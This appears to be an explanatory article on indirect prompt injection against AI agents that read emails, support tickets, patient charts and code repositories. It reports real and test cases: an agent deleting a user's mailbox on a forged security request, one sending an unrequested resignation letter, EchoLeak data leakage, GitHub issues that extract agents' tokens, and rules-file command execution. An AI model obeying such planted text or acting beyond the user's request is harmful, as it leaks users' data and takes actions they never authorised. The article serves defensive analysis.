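# Untrusted text inside trusted professional records as an attack surface for AI agents

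## How an AI assistant comes to obey text in a document

Indirect prompt injection is an attack on an AI assistant through the material it reads. An attacker writes instructions into an email, a support ticket, a code file or a patient note. Later, an assistant working for somebody else opens that text and follows those instructions instead of, or as well as, its user's. The attacker needs no password and never interacts with the assistant directly.

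A record is any document or entry that a professional may legitimately have an assistant work on. Outsiders have often written part of it, and strangers write most of what a support desk receives. Text in a record is untrusted if its author has no authority to direct the assistant. Nearly all untrusted text is harmless. However, a system's attack surface is all the places where an attacker can put something that the system will process, so records become part of an assistant's attack surface once it reads them.

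### Instructions and records in one sequence

A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude, receives a sequence of text and extends it one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Suppose a law firm builds an assistant on such a model to summarise letters. The firm's developers write standing instructions, known as the system prompt, for how to do the job. When a lawyer types a request, the software joins the system prompt, the request and the letter, in that order, and passes them to the model together. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, describe this input as a single continuous stream, which also holds the earlier conversation and the model's own reasoning.

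Markers in the stream, called role tags, show which text is the system prompt, which came from the user and which came from outside. They also imply that the system prompt outranks the user, and that the model may use outside material to inform its answer but should never follow instructions in it.

Developers train models to follow that ranking, with incomplete success. An operating system can refuse to let a visitor's account open a file. Current language models enforce no comparable boundary between instructions and data inside a prompt, according to *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre by David C, a technical director there.

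Telling the assistant to ignore every request in a letter would not help either, because the lawyer wants it to act on some requests from outsiders. If a client writes "please ring me before Friday", a good summary mentions it, and an assistant told to deal with the morning's post might properly put the call in the diary. The lawyer has probably never spelled out the limits on which requests the assistant should act on.

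### From text to action

A language model that only writes summaries can mislead its reader, but it would need tools to delete anything. An agent is a language model that can act through tools, for example by sending email, editing files or changing a database.

The mechanism is simpler than the word "agent" suggests. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers, sets it out:

1. The developer gives the model a list of available tools and the inputs that each one accepts, along with the user's message.
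2. The model produces a structured request that names a tool and fills in the inputs. This is the tool call.
3. Ordinary software carries out the request. The model itself never runs anything.
4. The software puts the output, called the tool result, into the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model.
5. The model asks for another tool or gives its final answer.

The US standards institute NIST (2025) defines an agent by this same loop, as software that repeatedly prompts a model, processes its output (often by calling a function) and feeds the results into the next prompt.

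An agent also uses tool calls to read. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* explains that when an agent in a web browser opens an email, the email's content comes back as a tool result. A stranger's words therefore enter the sequence in the middle of a job, just before the model produces its next step, which depends on everything in the sequence so far. The software at step 3 can't catch this unless a developer has added a check, because it receives the same request to delete a message whether the user or the email prompted it.

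### Direct and indirect injection

The name "prompt injection" dates from September 2022, when few assistants had tools. Riley Goodside had posted examples in which OpenAI's GPT-3, instructed to translate a piece of text, followed instructions in the text instead. A day later Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, argued that this was a security hole and proposed the name.

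Willison, a software developer, was borrowing from SQL injection, an old attack on databases. In that attack, a visitor types part of a database command into a form field, such as the username, and a poorly written program inserts it into its own command. Developers were building GPT-3 products in much the same way, by attaching whatever the user typed to a fixed instruction. Passing the command and the data to the database separately reliably prevents SQL injection. Willison hoped for an equivalent for language models, but in April 2023 he added a note that this looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, with the way models were then designed.

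Three days after his post, a recruitment company released a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to answer anyone who mentioned remote work. Twitter users soon got it to recite its own instructions.

Those users were attacking a bot they were talking to themselves. This is direct prompt injection, which NIST defines as an attack by the system's primary user. Direct attackers typically want to get output the developer has forbidden or to see the hidden instructions. The developer has reason to worry about them, but there is no innocent user between the attacker and the bot.

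Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, studied indirect prompt injection, their name for an attack in which someone other than the user prompts an assistant through content it reads. They built mock assistants on OpenAI's models, including GPT-4, with access to search, email, an address book and a memory, all filled with prepared content and cut off from real systems. They also had Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant, read web pages containing their instructions, which steered its responses. In most cases the effect lasted for the rest of the conversation. Bing Chat blocked some prompts when a user typed them but not when they appeared in a web page.

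In indirect prompt injection, the attacker is a third party who needs control over something the model will read. NIST points out that the person harmed is often the user. David C gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score CVs against a job description. One candidate's CV contains text addressed to the model, and the model approves the candidate for interview. The candidate only had to submit the CV and never had access to the recruiter's system.

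Three parties are involved: the user, who has the authority to set the task; the agent, which carries it out; and an outside author, who has written something the agent will come across. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) describes the outside author as a third party that is neither the user nor the AI. The developer is a fourth party, but in an indirect attack the developer and the user are usually on the same side. Permission to write somewhere does not give the outside author authority to direct the user's agent, a point that *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes about companies that publish material on their own products.

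OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) compares an AI agent to a customer service worker, who acts for an employer but deals with customers who may lie about refunds. The comparison is useful but limited, because the worker can tell the employer's instructions from customers' complaints fairly reliably. The two usually arrive through different channels, whereas an agent receives both in one sequence of text.

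### The mailbox deletion test

Anthropic ran red-teaming exercises, which are authorised attempts to make a system fail, before giving 1,000 paying subscribers a trial version of a browser extension that let Claude view web pages, click buttons and fill in forms for them. *Piloting Claude for Chrome*, which the company published in August 2025, describes one attack that worked.

Claude was processing the user's inbox, a routine task for an assistant. Anthropic gives no more detail about the request, and nothing in its account suggests that the user had asked Claude to clear out the inbox.

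The attacker had sent one of the messages, posing as the user's employer and claiming that emails needed to be deleted for security reasons. Claude opened it like any other message, so its text was added, as a tool result, to the sequence that already contained the user's request.

Claude then selected the user's emails and deleted them without asking first. It reported that it had deleted them "as requested by the security team". No security team had requested anything, and even a real one would not have been Claude's user. Claude had treated the message's unverified claim about its sender as a reason to act.

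The email could cause the deletion only because Claude had two permissions. The first was access to the mailbox. Users of the extension granted access one website at a time, and access to a mail site for reading messages also allowed deleting them. The second was permission to act without asking. Anthropic ran all these tests in "autonomous mode", an experimental setting in which Claude worked without the usual confirmations, though some safeguards remained for highly sensitive actions. In the ordinary mode, Claude asked before taking "high-risk" actions, and Anthropic gave publishing, purchasing and sharing personal data as examples. Those examples do not include deleting mail, so it is unclear whether the ordinary mode would have prevented the deletion.

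OpenAI, borrowing from conventional security engineering, says an attacker needs a source, which is a way to influence the system, and a sink, which is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. Here the source was an inbox that anyone could write to, and the sink was Claude's ability to delete. If Claude had only been able to read the mail, the same email could at worst have produced a strange summary.

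Anthropic reported that, with its new defences in place, Claude identified this email as probable phishing and left the mailbox alone. Across all the tests, attacks succeeded 23.6 percent of the time without the new defences and 11.2 percent with them. The released version of the extension now also has a classifier (a program that sorts inputs into categories) that compares each action with the user's request before it is carried out.

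### What the user can lose

Deleted mail is at least easy to notice. Other harms are harder to see, and some need far less access.

Text in a document can cause an assistant to give a false summary even if the assistant has no tool beyond the ability to read. Greshake and colleagues got Bing Chat to misreport its search results, and they worried that the same could happen to people who rely on such systems for medical, financial or legal research. A milder version is a slanted recommendation. In one of OpenAI's examples, an assistant recommends a poor match to someone looking for a flat because the listing contained text aimed at the assistant.

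Wang and colleagues measured the effect of such slanting by letting a seller control only the material attached to its own product, with GPT-5 as the buyer's assistant. Compared with neutral material, the seller's text raised the share of cases in which the buyer approved the product by an average of 34 to 77 percentage points, depending on which of three test environments they used. The buyers were language models, so the effect on people could be quite different. The seller did not have to invent any facts about the product. It also did not need to know anything about the buyer, because the assistant knew the buyer's preferences and tailored the pitch to them.

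An AI agent can leak data if it has access to private information and a way to send it out. An email assistant has both. NIST describes one that forwards messages to an attacker's inbox, and OpenAI imagines a user who asks an agent to answer the overnight email and ends up sharing bank statements. Sometimes the user hands over the data. In a test by Greshake and colleagues, a researcher playing the user asked Bing Chat about the next day's weather. The assistant answered, then began asking friendly questions about the user's plans and work, because the attackers had given it the goal of finding out the user's real name.

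OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an unauthorised action more embarrassing than the mailbox deletion. OpenAI had trained a model to search for attacks on its own browser agent, and that model placed an email in a test user's inbox. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email and followed the instructions in it. It sent the chief executive a resignation letter in the user's name and never wrote the reply.

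An omission may never come to light, unlike a resignation, which will be discovered by the next morning. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests a scenario in which a user asks an assistant to check for urgent email. The inbox contains a message from the attacker that looks like marketing and another message about a contract deadline. If the attack succeeds, the assistant marks the deadline message as read and gives the user an ordinary-looking summary that omits it.

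Every sentence of that summary could be true. Most agents keep a history of their tool calls, and the change would be in it. But Dziemian and colleagues note that these logs are too long and complicated for people to check effectively, and that users tend to look only at the final answer. A user who suspected something could search the mailbox and find the message, but this one asked what was urgent, got an answer, and has no reason to look.

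## Trust in a record and trust in its authors

The user who missed the deadline message had good reason to trust the mailbox. Nobody had broken into it, and every message had arrived in the normal way, including the attacker's, since mailboxes accept mail from strangers.

Trust in a record can rest on its storage, its supplier or its authors. A hospital keeps its charts on a system with logins and a history of changes, so a doctor can be fairly sure that nobody has secretly altered a note since a colleague filed it. If a letter arrives over a secure link from another hospital, the doctor also knows who supplied it. Neither fact establishes who wrote a particular sentence. Suppose a patient fills in a medication list in a specialist's waiting room, and the specialist's office scans it and sends it to the family doctor with the specialist's letter. The family doctor then has a list written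 by the patient, even though it came from a reputable supplier and is stored securely.

All of this bears on whether an agent should believe the record. Whether it should carry out a request in the record depends instead on whether the passage containing the request has authority to instruct. A passage has that authority for a particular action if the user or the developer wrote it as an instruction, or if one of them has delegated that kind of decision to its author or to the document.

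Model developers draw a similar line. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, builds on the ranking that role tags imply. OpenAI's own rules rank above the developer's and the user's, and tool results and quoted text have no authority unless a higher-ranking instruction delegates some to them. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) uses the word "principals" for those whose instructions Claude should give weight to, and treats instructions in a shared email as information about the email. It also says Claude may reasonably trust the output of a well-established programming tool without being bound by instructions in that output.

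### Who writes in four kinds of record

| Record | Who can write in it | What its reader usually assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Patient chart | Clinicians and clerks; laboratories; other hospitals, by letter; patients, through questionnaires and portal messages | A clinician wrote or checked it |
| Inbox | Anyone who has the address | Familiar senders are genuine, and a filter has caught most of the rest |
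| Ticket queue | Customers, or anyone who can fill in the form; support staff, in internal notes | The customer describes a problem and staff decide what to do |
| Code repository | Maintainers; outside contributors, with a maintainer's approval; on many public projects, anyone who reports a bug | Somebody has reviewed it |

These assumptions developed among human readers and serve them fairly well. Support staff can see at a glance which box holds the customer's words and which holds a colleague's note, but an agent may receive both in a single tool result. In a code repository, reviewers usually check the code, but a bug report appears as soon as someone submits it.

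*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) includes log entries and database records among the places where an agent may encounter instructions from someone other than its operator. Software writes a log but often copies in text that a visitor typed, which makes the visitor an author who is easy to forget.

### The right to contribute and the right to instruct

Wang and colleagues use the term "authority mismatch" for the gap between permission to write and authority to direct an agent. A web page's author may decide what the page says, and a tool's provider may decide what data the tool returns, but neither may redefine the user's task. In their account, security fails when outside text influences the agent's reasoning or actions as though it had authority to instruct.

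The failure therefore occurs when the agent reads the record. A customer who writes instructions to an AI in a support ticket has used the form as the company allows. Tighter control over who can open the ticket system would not help much, because the company wants customers to write there.

Security engineers have long called a program that misuses its authority on someone else's behalf a confused deputy. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) treat prompt injection as a variety of this problem. For example, a customer who writes a support ticket can't issue a refund, but the ticket's text can lead an agent to issue one using permissions it holds for the support team. They recommend keeping two maps of any such system, one of who holds authority and who passed it to them, and one of where each piece of content came from. An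 inbox belongs on both maps because an agent needs permission to read it and other people's instructions arrive through it.

Proving who wrote a message doesn't settle whether an agent should act on it. Surapani and colleagues distinguish authentication, which establishes who somebody is, from authorization, which establishes what they may do. A mail system might prove that a message came from a supplier, but the user decides whether the supplier may have the agent change the bank details on an invoice.

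Users and developers can delegate their authority to outside text, sometimes carelessly. *Semantic Overlays* (2026) tests a defence that marks outside text as data for the model. The attacks that still succeeded were those in which the developer had told the model to use the data as instructions, for example by asking it to follow the steps in a document. Those steps then carried the developer's authority despite the marking. Delegation can also be partial. In an example from the April 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a developer tells a shop's assistant to adapt its style to a customer's saved preferences. The preferences include a request for a particular sign-off and an instruction to grant any shipping discount the customer requests. The assistant should use the sign-off and refuse the discount.

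### How injection differs from similar attacks

A chart that lists the wrong allergy will mislead any assistant or doctor who believes it. The remedy for a false fact like this is to check it. An injected instruction can do harm even if every fact in the record is correct, because it changes what the agent is trying to do.

Trust in a record is hardest to separate from trust in its authors when the false fact concerns permission. In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) give the example of an email whose sender asks for a travel refund and says the department head has approved it. If that is true, the agent should probably pay. They tested two of Meta's injection detectors on thousands of paired emails that differed in a single clause, which in one version claimed prior authorization. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the detectors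 scored 0.43 and 0.59. These low scores aren't very surprising, since the detectors are meant to detect typical attack wording and neither version contained any.

Phishing deceives people into using their authority for an attacker. The email in Anthropic's mailbox deletion test resembled phishing, but it worked on Claude, and the user may never have seen it. Training staff to spot suspicious messages protects them only from the messages they read.

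Training data poisoning happens much earlier. An attacker corrupts the data a developer uses to build a model, and the fault affects everyone who uses that model. An injected email does not change the model, so after someone deletes the email, the next session is normal unless the agent has saved something from the email.

In a jailbreak, the user tries to get the model to break its developer's rules. Ye and colleagues count a jailbreak as a direct prompt injection only if the user's text impersonates a more privileged source, such as the system prompt. By that definition, a user who gets the model to break the rules through repeated argument alone has jailbroken it without injecting anything.

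It matters which of these attacks a defence addresses. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) divides an agent into seven layers. It places jailbreaks and backdoors at the layer of the underlying model, and prompt injection at the layer where the agent uses tools. Chu argues that a control at one layer cannot detect an attack confined to another.

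A username field has no legitimate reason to contain a database command, so a program can prevent SQL injection by treating the whole field as data. Prompt injection is different because the input may be full of legitimate requests, as a support ticket is. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) explains that a system would also have to find the new instructions inside the data and then decide which of them to follow. Conventional software has policies for making that decision, but agents don't have an equivalent yet.

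### Five hard cases

Stripping every instruction out of a record before the agent sees it would be simpler than sorting them, but it can also remove legitimate ones. *PISanitizer* (2025) describes a tool that strips instructions this way, and reports that in 11 of 13 cases examined on a standard set of agent tasks, the text contained harmless instructions that the task needed. A person or a program therefore has to sort the instructions, and it helps to ask who has authority over the action and whether the user would endorse it.

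A user should count as endorsing an action if they would approve it after seeing the same text as the agent and understanding what the action would do. A user who sees only a preview may approve something that the full text would have made alarming. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) makes the related point that when people inspect the source of an instruction, their approval depends on whether the screen shows them what the agent received.

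A colleague's note in a chart might ask the doctor to call a patient back about her results. The colleague has every right to ask the doctor for this, but no authority over the doctor's software. If the doctor has asked the assistant for a summary, it should include the request but not place the call. If the doctor has asked it to organise the day's follow-up, it should probably schedule the call. In both cases, what the assistant should do depends on the doctor's own request. *Security–Fidelity Tradeoffs* (2026) separates three things a model can do with an instruction in its material: execute it, process it as data, or ignore it. If the assistant ignored the note, the patient would not get her call, but the assistant would still look perfectly safe in a test that only counted obeyed instructions.

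Models are not good at noticing such limits. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian gave Meta's LLaMA-3.3-70B, an open model from 2024, emails that invited an automatic reply. When the user had asked only for read-only help such as a summary, the model still replied to 49.8 percent of the ordinary emails and 54.0 percent of those that falsely claimed prior authorization. The false claim added only about four points, so most of the failure came from disregarding what the user had asked for. A version of the model trained to resist prompt injection did worse, replying to 85.1 and 88.2 percent respectively. In separate tests, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian found that agents were also more vulnerable to requests outside their remit when they had no history with the user.

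The maintainers of a code repository may include a file telling contributors to run certain tests before submitting a change. They are entitled to set the terms on which they accept changes. A programmer who asks an agent to fix a bug and submit the fix would want it to run the tests, even if the request doesn't mention the file. This implied delegation is hard to reconcile with a rule that requires explicit delegation. OpenAI's April 2025 text allowed outside content to carry authority only if a higher-ranking instruction "explicitly" delegated it. The October edition omits "explicitly" from the same sentence.

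The programmer's endorsement covers normal instructions for contributing, but it would not cover an instruction in the same file to hand over the programmer's passwords. In an example from OpenAI, a user tells an assistant to follow the security procedures on a company wiki, where an attacker has added instructions to turn off two-factor authentication and give outsiders administrator rights. The user delegated explicitly, yet OpenAI still wants the assistant to stop and ask. That seems right, since the user meant to delegate to the IT department, not to an attacker who had gained access to the page.

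A patient's portal message is more delicate because patients have authority over their own care. Suppose a patient requests a repeat prescription and adds that she doesn't want her records shared with a former clinic. She is not the assistant's user, and the clinician would probably want the assistant to draft the prescription for review but not issue it. But her refusal to share records deserves more weight than an ordinary request. Surapani and colleagues put the people whom the data describe at the top of their hierarchy of authority, alongside users, because those people's consent can limit what a system may do. Anthropic similarly distinguishes the people Claude acts for from those whose interests it should consider. A patient's message can therefore be a good reason for the assistant to hold back or alert the clinician, without being a command.

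A manager forwards a supplier's email with the note "please deal with this." The supplier asks for payment of an overdue invoice and gives a new bank account. The mail system can confirm that the manager sent the note, but not that the supplier's message is trustworthy, and the manager may have only skimmed it. "Deal with this" plausibly covers checking the invoice and preparing the payment. The new account needs a separate check, and the user would want to know about it. Agents can easily fail to keep such requests separate. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian report that permission for one request in a message carried over to another in up to 65 percent of cases.

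Even a user's own message can contain text that someone else wrote. OpenAI describes a user who pastes in an article and asks for help summarising it in an email to colleagues, unaware that the article's last line is an instruction to search the user's mailbox and forward private data. OpenAI wants the assistant to write the summary, point out the instruction and ask whether the user meant to include it.

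The fifth case is a true statement placed to mislead, such as a seller's product page that mentions only the features in which the product beats its rivals. The seller is entitled to write this and it contains no instruction, but a user might still resent the result. The experiments by Wang and colleagues come close to this case, although their seller also gave the assistant directions. With GPT-5 as both assistant and simulated buyer, the buyer in one test environment chose the seller's product 11.8 percent of the time when the material was neutral and 43.8 percent when the seller directed the assistant to promote it. When the seller also told the assistant to link the product's real features to the buyer's needs, the buyer chose it 79.9 percent of the time.

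Those directions were injections. Without them, the text would be advertising, which misleads people too. It makes sense to reserve the term "injection" for text that takes over the agent's task. Under that definition, a perfect defence against injection would still leave assistants open to being misled by cleverly selected facts.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue informally that no fixed rule can stop every attack that relies on invented context without also blocking some legitimate requests, since an attacker can always supply a context that would justify the action if it were real. For example, an email might ask for confirmation of a meeting because an important client has been waiting since Monday and may leave. Confirming serves the user if the story is true, but the same request is an attack if someone made the story up.

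The argument holds only if the agent can't check the claim. It might be able to check the travel refund, if the company records approvals in an expense system that the claimant can't edit. There is no similar record of whether a client is impatient, so the agent would have to ask the user or limit itself to steps that are easy to undo.

### Labelling each passage with its author

If the problem is that an agent loses track of who wrote what, an obvious proposal is to label every passage with its author. Surapani and colleagues want each action checked against both who holds authority and where the content behind it came from, which requires some record of origin. With these labels, a chart assistant could tell a nurse's note from a patient's questionnaire, and a clinic could set different rules for each.

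A label shows only who wrote a piece of text. Even when a portal message is correctly labeled "Patient", the clinic must still decide which actions a patient's message is allowed to trigger.

The model also has to act on the label. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) warns that labels can have no effect, and Ye and colleagues found evidence of this inside the models they examined. The models inferred a passage's source largely from how it sounded, even when its role tag showed a different source.

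Ordinary office work removes labels showing who wrote what before any AI model is involved. When a doctor copies last month's history into today's note, the system records today's doctor as the author of all of it. Scanning is worse because a letter becomes an image filed under the name of the clerk who scanned it. When software later converts that image to text, there is no login or message header to identify the writer, only whatever name appears on the page. Even when nobody has copied anything, an author label doesn't show the source of reported speech. If a nurse writes down a patient's request, the label correctly names the nurse as the author, but the content came from the patient.

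Summaries do the same thing faster. Hu (2026), in *Silence Is Endorsement*, marked claims of authorization as unverified and had language models process them in routine summarising and note-keeping. Without any attack, the summaries lost the warning outright in 10 to 13 percent of cases, and the condensed notes for the agent's memory lost it in 36 to 90 percent, depending on the model. The note-keeping models were small, so larger ones may do better. Hu tracked a warning about verification rather than an author's name, but a name seems at least as easy to lose.

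Agents on long jobs can't avoid this step, because software periodically replaces the earlier part of the session with a summary to save space. *Compaction Laundering* (2026) argues that flattening the text into a summary inherently loses track of where it came from.

Labels therefore have to be stored outside the prose, as data that software carries along with each passage. In *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026), filtering an agent's memory by source failed if it came after an ordinary summariser, which had already removed the information about sources. Source notes written into the text were not enough either, and the system still needed a check before each action. Ordinary activity logs can't recover the missing source information afterwards. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) points out that a log may show that an agent read a web page and later sent an email without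 showing whether the recipient's address came from the page or from the user.

Even if labels survive, somebody must decide how to label a summary that combines text from several authors. The cautious choice is to give it the authority of its least trusted source. That would make almost every summary of a patient chart untrusted, since nearly all of them include something the patient wrote.

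## Attacks through email, support tickets and source code

An assistant that searches a company's mail and files combines text by different authors, much as a summary of a patient chart does. Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Outlook, Word and Microsoft's other office programs, uses retrieval-augmented generation. Before the model answers a question, software searches the material the user can open and adds what seems relevant to the prompt. A stranger's email can therefore end up in the same prompt as a confidential contract.

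### EchoLeak

In January 2025 Aim Labs, Aim Security's research group, told Microsoft about a flaw it named EchoLeak, which meant a single email could make Copilot leak a company's data to an outsider. Copilot's default settings left companies already using it open to the attack, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users*.

The attacker needed no account at the victim's company. *EchoLeak*, Reddy and Gujral's case study of the flaw, describes an email that had to get past several protections in turn, including Microsoft's classifier for catching injected instructions. Researchers call such an attack "zero-click" because the victim does not have to open an attachment or follow a link. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* reported that the attacker could obtain any data in Copilot's context. The context is the text the model is processing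 at that moment, so the loss would depend on what Copilot had retrieved.

Microsoft finalised its fix in May 2025 and published an advisory on 11 June, the day Aim Labs released its report. The flaw is listed as CVE-2025-32711 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, with a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. Customers did not have to do anything. The researchers had shown that the attack worked on Copilot, but *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction*, published by The Hacker News, reported no evidence of malicious use, and Microsoft said that no attacker had reached users' sensitive data.

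Aim Labs described EchoLeak as the first zero-click vulnerability in an AI system, but Willison (2025) called it an extended variant of an attack that researchers had already found in a dozen products. He calls the combination that makes the attack possible the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to an attacker's text, and a way to send data out. Copilot needs the first two because its job is to search private files and incoming mail, so the obvious defense is to block the ways it can send data out.

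### Phishing for two readers

Criminals have also tried to reach AI assistants by email, with less success. *Threat Spotlight* (2025), by the email security vendor Barracuda, described malicious prompts inside harmless-looking emails as early as July 2025. On 7 October 2026, Barracuda described a phishing campaign that addressed both the employee and their assistant in the same message.

Mascellino (2026) summarises the findings in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*. The sample email came from a public-sector domain and looked like ordinary internal correspondence. It carried an attachment that would expose the employee to password theft or malicious software, along with text aimed at the assistant that could make a summary present the message as legitimate or urgent.

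The assistant in this scheme doesn't need the ability to delete or send anything, which Claude had in the mailbox deletion test. It only has to recommend the email to someone who would otherwise have ignored it, and that person then opens the attachment using their own access.

Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was, and Mascellino does not mention any assistant that was fooled by it. The company also described an invoice email that told an assistant to add a false task about changing a supplier's payment details, and a message that posed as maintenance to get a customer support bot to reveal its configuration. Mascellino does not say whether either attack worked.

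Two weeks later, on 22 October, another email security company, Sublime Security, observed a campaign much like the invoice example, which *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes. The emails typically went to financial controllers, the people who oversee a company's accounts. They contained invoices for around $88,000 in the name of a North American cybersecurity company and offered a 10 percent discount that was about to expire. The senders posed as founders or chief executives of the recipient's own company and included made-up earlier replies.

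All of that is familiar invoice fraud. The new part was a modest instruction: any agent that read the mailbox was to forward the email and its invoice, unchanged, to an address at the recipient's own company that looked like the accounts payable department's.

A clerk who receives an invoice from the controller's mailbox has some reason to think the controller approved it. Forwarding the invoice would not have moved money or sent data outside the company, so a rule against emailing outsiders, which might have stopped an attack that steals data, would not have stopped this one.

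Sublime tried the email on several models. Some never mentioned the instruction, some included it in a summary, and some recognised it as an injection and recommended reporting the message. Trent does not report that any model or any company's agent forwarded the email. The results are hardest to interpret for the models that never mentioned the instruction, because they may have disregarded it or never received it in readable form.

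Until then, criminals had mostly aimed their injections at AI security filters. Scholten and Filar (2026), in *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection*, said in June that almost all the injections Sublime had seen in real email tried to persuade such a filter that a malicious message was safe. Fooling a filter gets the message delivered but doesn't give the sender access to anyone's mailbox. "We did not see it work," a researcher named Wescott told IT Brew after seeing a few dozen such emails in one week.

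These reports do not all use "direct" and "indirect" in the same way. Sublime Security's *Shut down prompt injection attacks targeting AI email agents and tools* uses "indirect" for text that targets a filter and "direct" for text that tells an assistant to do something. Both are indirect by the definitions that NIST and Greshake et al. use.

Neither October campaign has a known victim. Barracuda and Sublime both sell protection against such emails, so they would benefit from publicising any successful attack they found. But a company that inspects mail on arrival may never learn what a customer's assistant did with a message. The lack of reported successes is therefore only mildly reassuring.

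### Tickets that reach an agent with keys

The best-documented attacks through tickets come from software projects, where the ticket queue is often public. GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, calls a ticket an issue, and anyone with an account can open one on most public projects. Outsiders can also submit a pull request, which is a proposed change to the code that the maintainers can accept or reject.

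Many projects now use agents to sort issues and review pull requests. These agents often run on GitHub Actions, a service that starts a program when something happens in the repository, such as someone opening an issue. The program commonly receives a token, which works like a password and may let it change the repository. It may also have keys to other services. A stranger can start such an agent by posting text for it to read, without any employee being involved.

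In April 2026 Aonan Guan, a security engineer, disclosed an attack on three agents of this kind, with help from Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* lists them as Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's Copilot Agent. Text in a pull request's title, an issue or a comment could make the agents leak the keys and tokens they were running with. As with EchoLeak, researchers demonstrated the attack on products already in use.

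Claude Code Security Review checks proposed code for security problems. It is most useful on changes from people the maintainers don't know, so a project can't protect it by showing it only trusted colleagues' work. The project can avoid giving it valuable keys, though some agents of this kind need at least a token to post comments.

All three vendors paid the researchers a bounty for reporting a flaw. None published a security advisory or obtained a CVE number, according to Claw Times, a news site citing The Register.

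Oddly, EchoLeak did receive a CVE number, although customers had nothing to install. A project that runs a review agent in its own workflow may have to update the agent or reduce its permissions. Security teams commonly use CVE numbers to find software that needs attention, so a team that relies on them could have missed this problem. Which keys an agent can reach is an ordinary design decision that a new version can change, so that part of the problem belongs in a catalogue of fixable flaws. The vendors might fairly reply that the weakness in the model itself does not, because no current model is free of it.

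*Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (Nakibly and Babo, 2026) documents a similar attack attempted on Google's own Gemini CLI repository in July 2026, three months after the disclosure. An outsider opened an issue that looked to maintainers like an ordinary bug report about a crash on startup. The project's agents also received text that did not appear on the page. This text posed as official maintenance and told the agent that looks for duplicate reports to expose its access token.

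This was a real attempt on a working project, but no public evidence shows that Google's agent complied. The author's motive is also unknown. Nakibly and Babo count text as an attack if it tries to turn somebody else's agent against the people it works for, whether the writer is a thief or a researcher hoping for a bounty.

They found the issue in a search of about 143 million issues, pull requests and comments, most of them from June to September 2026. The search looked for text that agents would receive but people viewing the page would not see. It found 43 attacks on other people's agents, or one in every 3.3 million items. More than half targeted an agent that the maintainers themselves used for sorting, reviewing or testing. One in five named that agent's real tools or output fields, which means the attacker had first read how the project set the agent up.

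The true number must be higher, since the search could not find attacks in visible text, such as a pull request's title. Such attacks are hard to count. When Nakibly and Babo searched a month of GitHub text for typical attack phrases, 123 candidates remained after initial filtering, and 116 of those were false alarms. Many were ordinary English that happened to match, and others came from people reporting or discussing prompt injection.

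To find out whether the 43 attacks could work, the two researchers replayed them offline against five models standing in for the targeted agents. The attacks succeeded against one small, fast model in 19 percent of cases. None succeeded after the researchers removed the text that GitHub does not display. The small model's result matters because a project might choose such a model for low-cost, repetitive work like sorting thousands of issues.

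An issue can also do harm when a developer's own assistant reads it. *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) describes a demonstration that used GitHub's connector for the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for linking assistants to outside tools. The developer had given the assistant a token that covered both public and private repositories. Instructions in a stranger's public issue led the assistant to read private material and put it where the stranger could see it. The connector did not ask the developer for confirmation before each file.

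### Success rates in tests of coding agents

Maloyan and Namiot review 78 earlier studies and ran no experiments of their own. The attack success rates they give for AI coding editors, 41 to 84 percent, come from a single study, *Your AI, My Shell* (2025).

That study introduced AIShellJack, a testing program with 314 attack texts covering 70 techniques from MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of how intruders operate. The texts were in rules files, which describe a project's conventions to coding assistants. In the scenario, a developer copies a stranger's repository, opens it in an AI editor and asks for ordinary help. The assistant reads the rules file as part of its configuration and runs the attacker's commands.

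The editors were Cursor and GitHub Copilot. The security company Endor Labs points out that the test had automatic approval and automatic execution switched on, so no developer saw a command before it ran. The attacker also had the advantage of using a rules file, which assistants are supposed to follow, like a project's instructions for contributors. An assistant that obeys one is partly doing what its makers intended. An 84 percent success rate under those conditions is weak evidence of how often an attack would succeed against an editor that stops to ask, or through instructions in a customer's ticket.

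It is unclear what the 84 percent measures. Maloyan and Namiot apply it to data theft, while Endor Labs quotes the study as applying it to the execution of malicious commands. Maloyan and Namiot's review also gives inconsistent totals, with 42 attack techniques and 18 defences in the abstract but 31 and 12 in the introduction, so it is more useful as a guide to the literature than as a source of figures.

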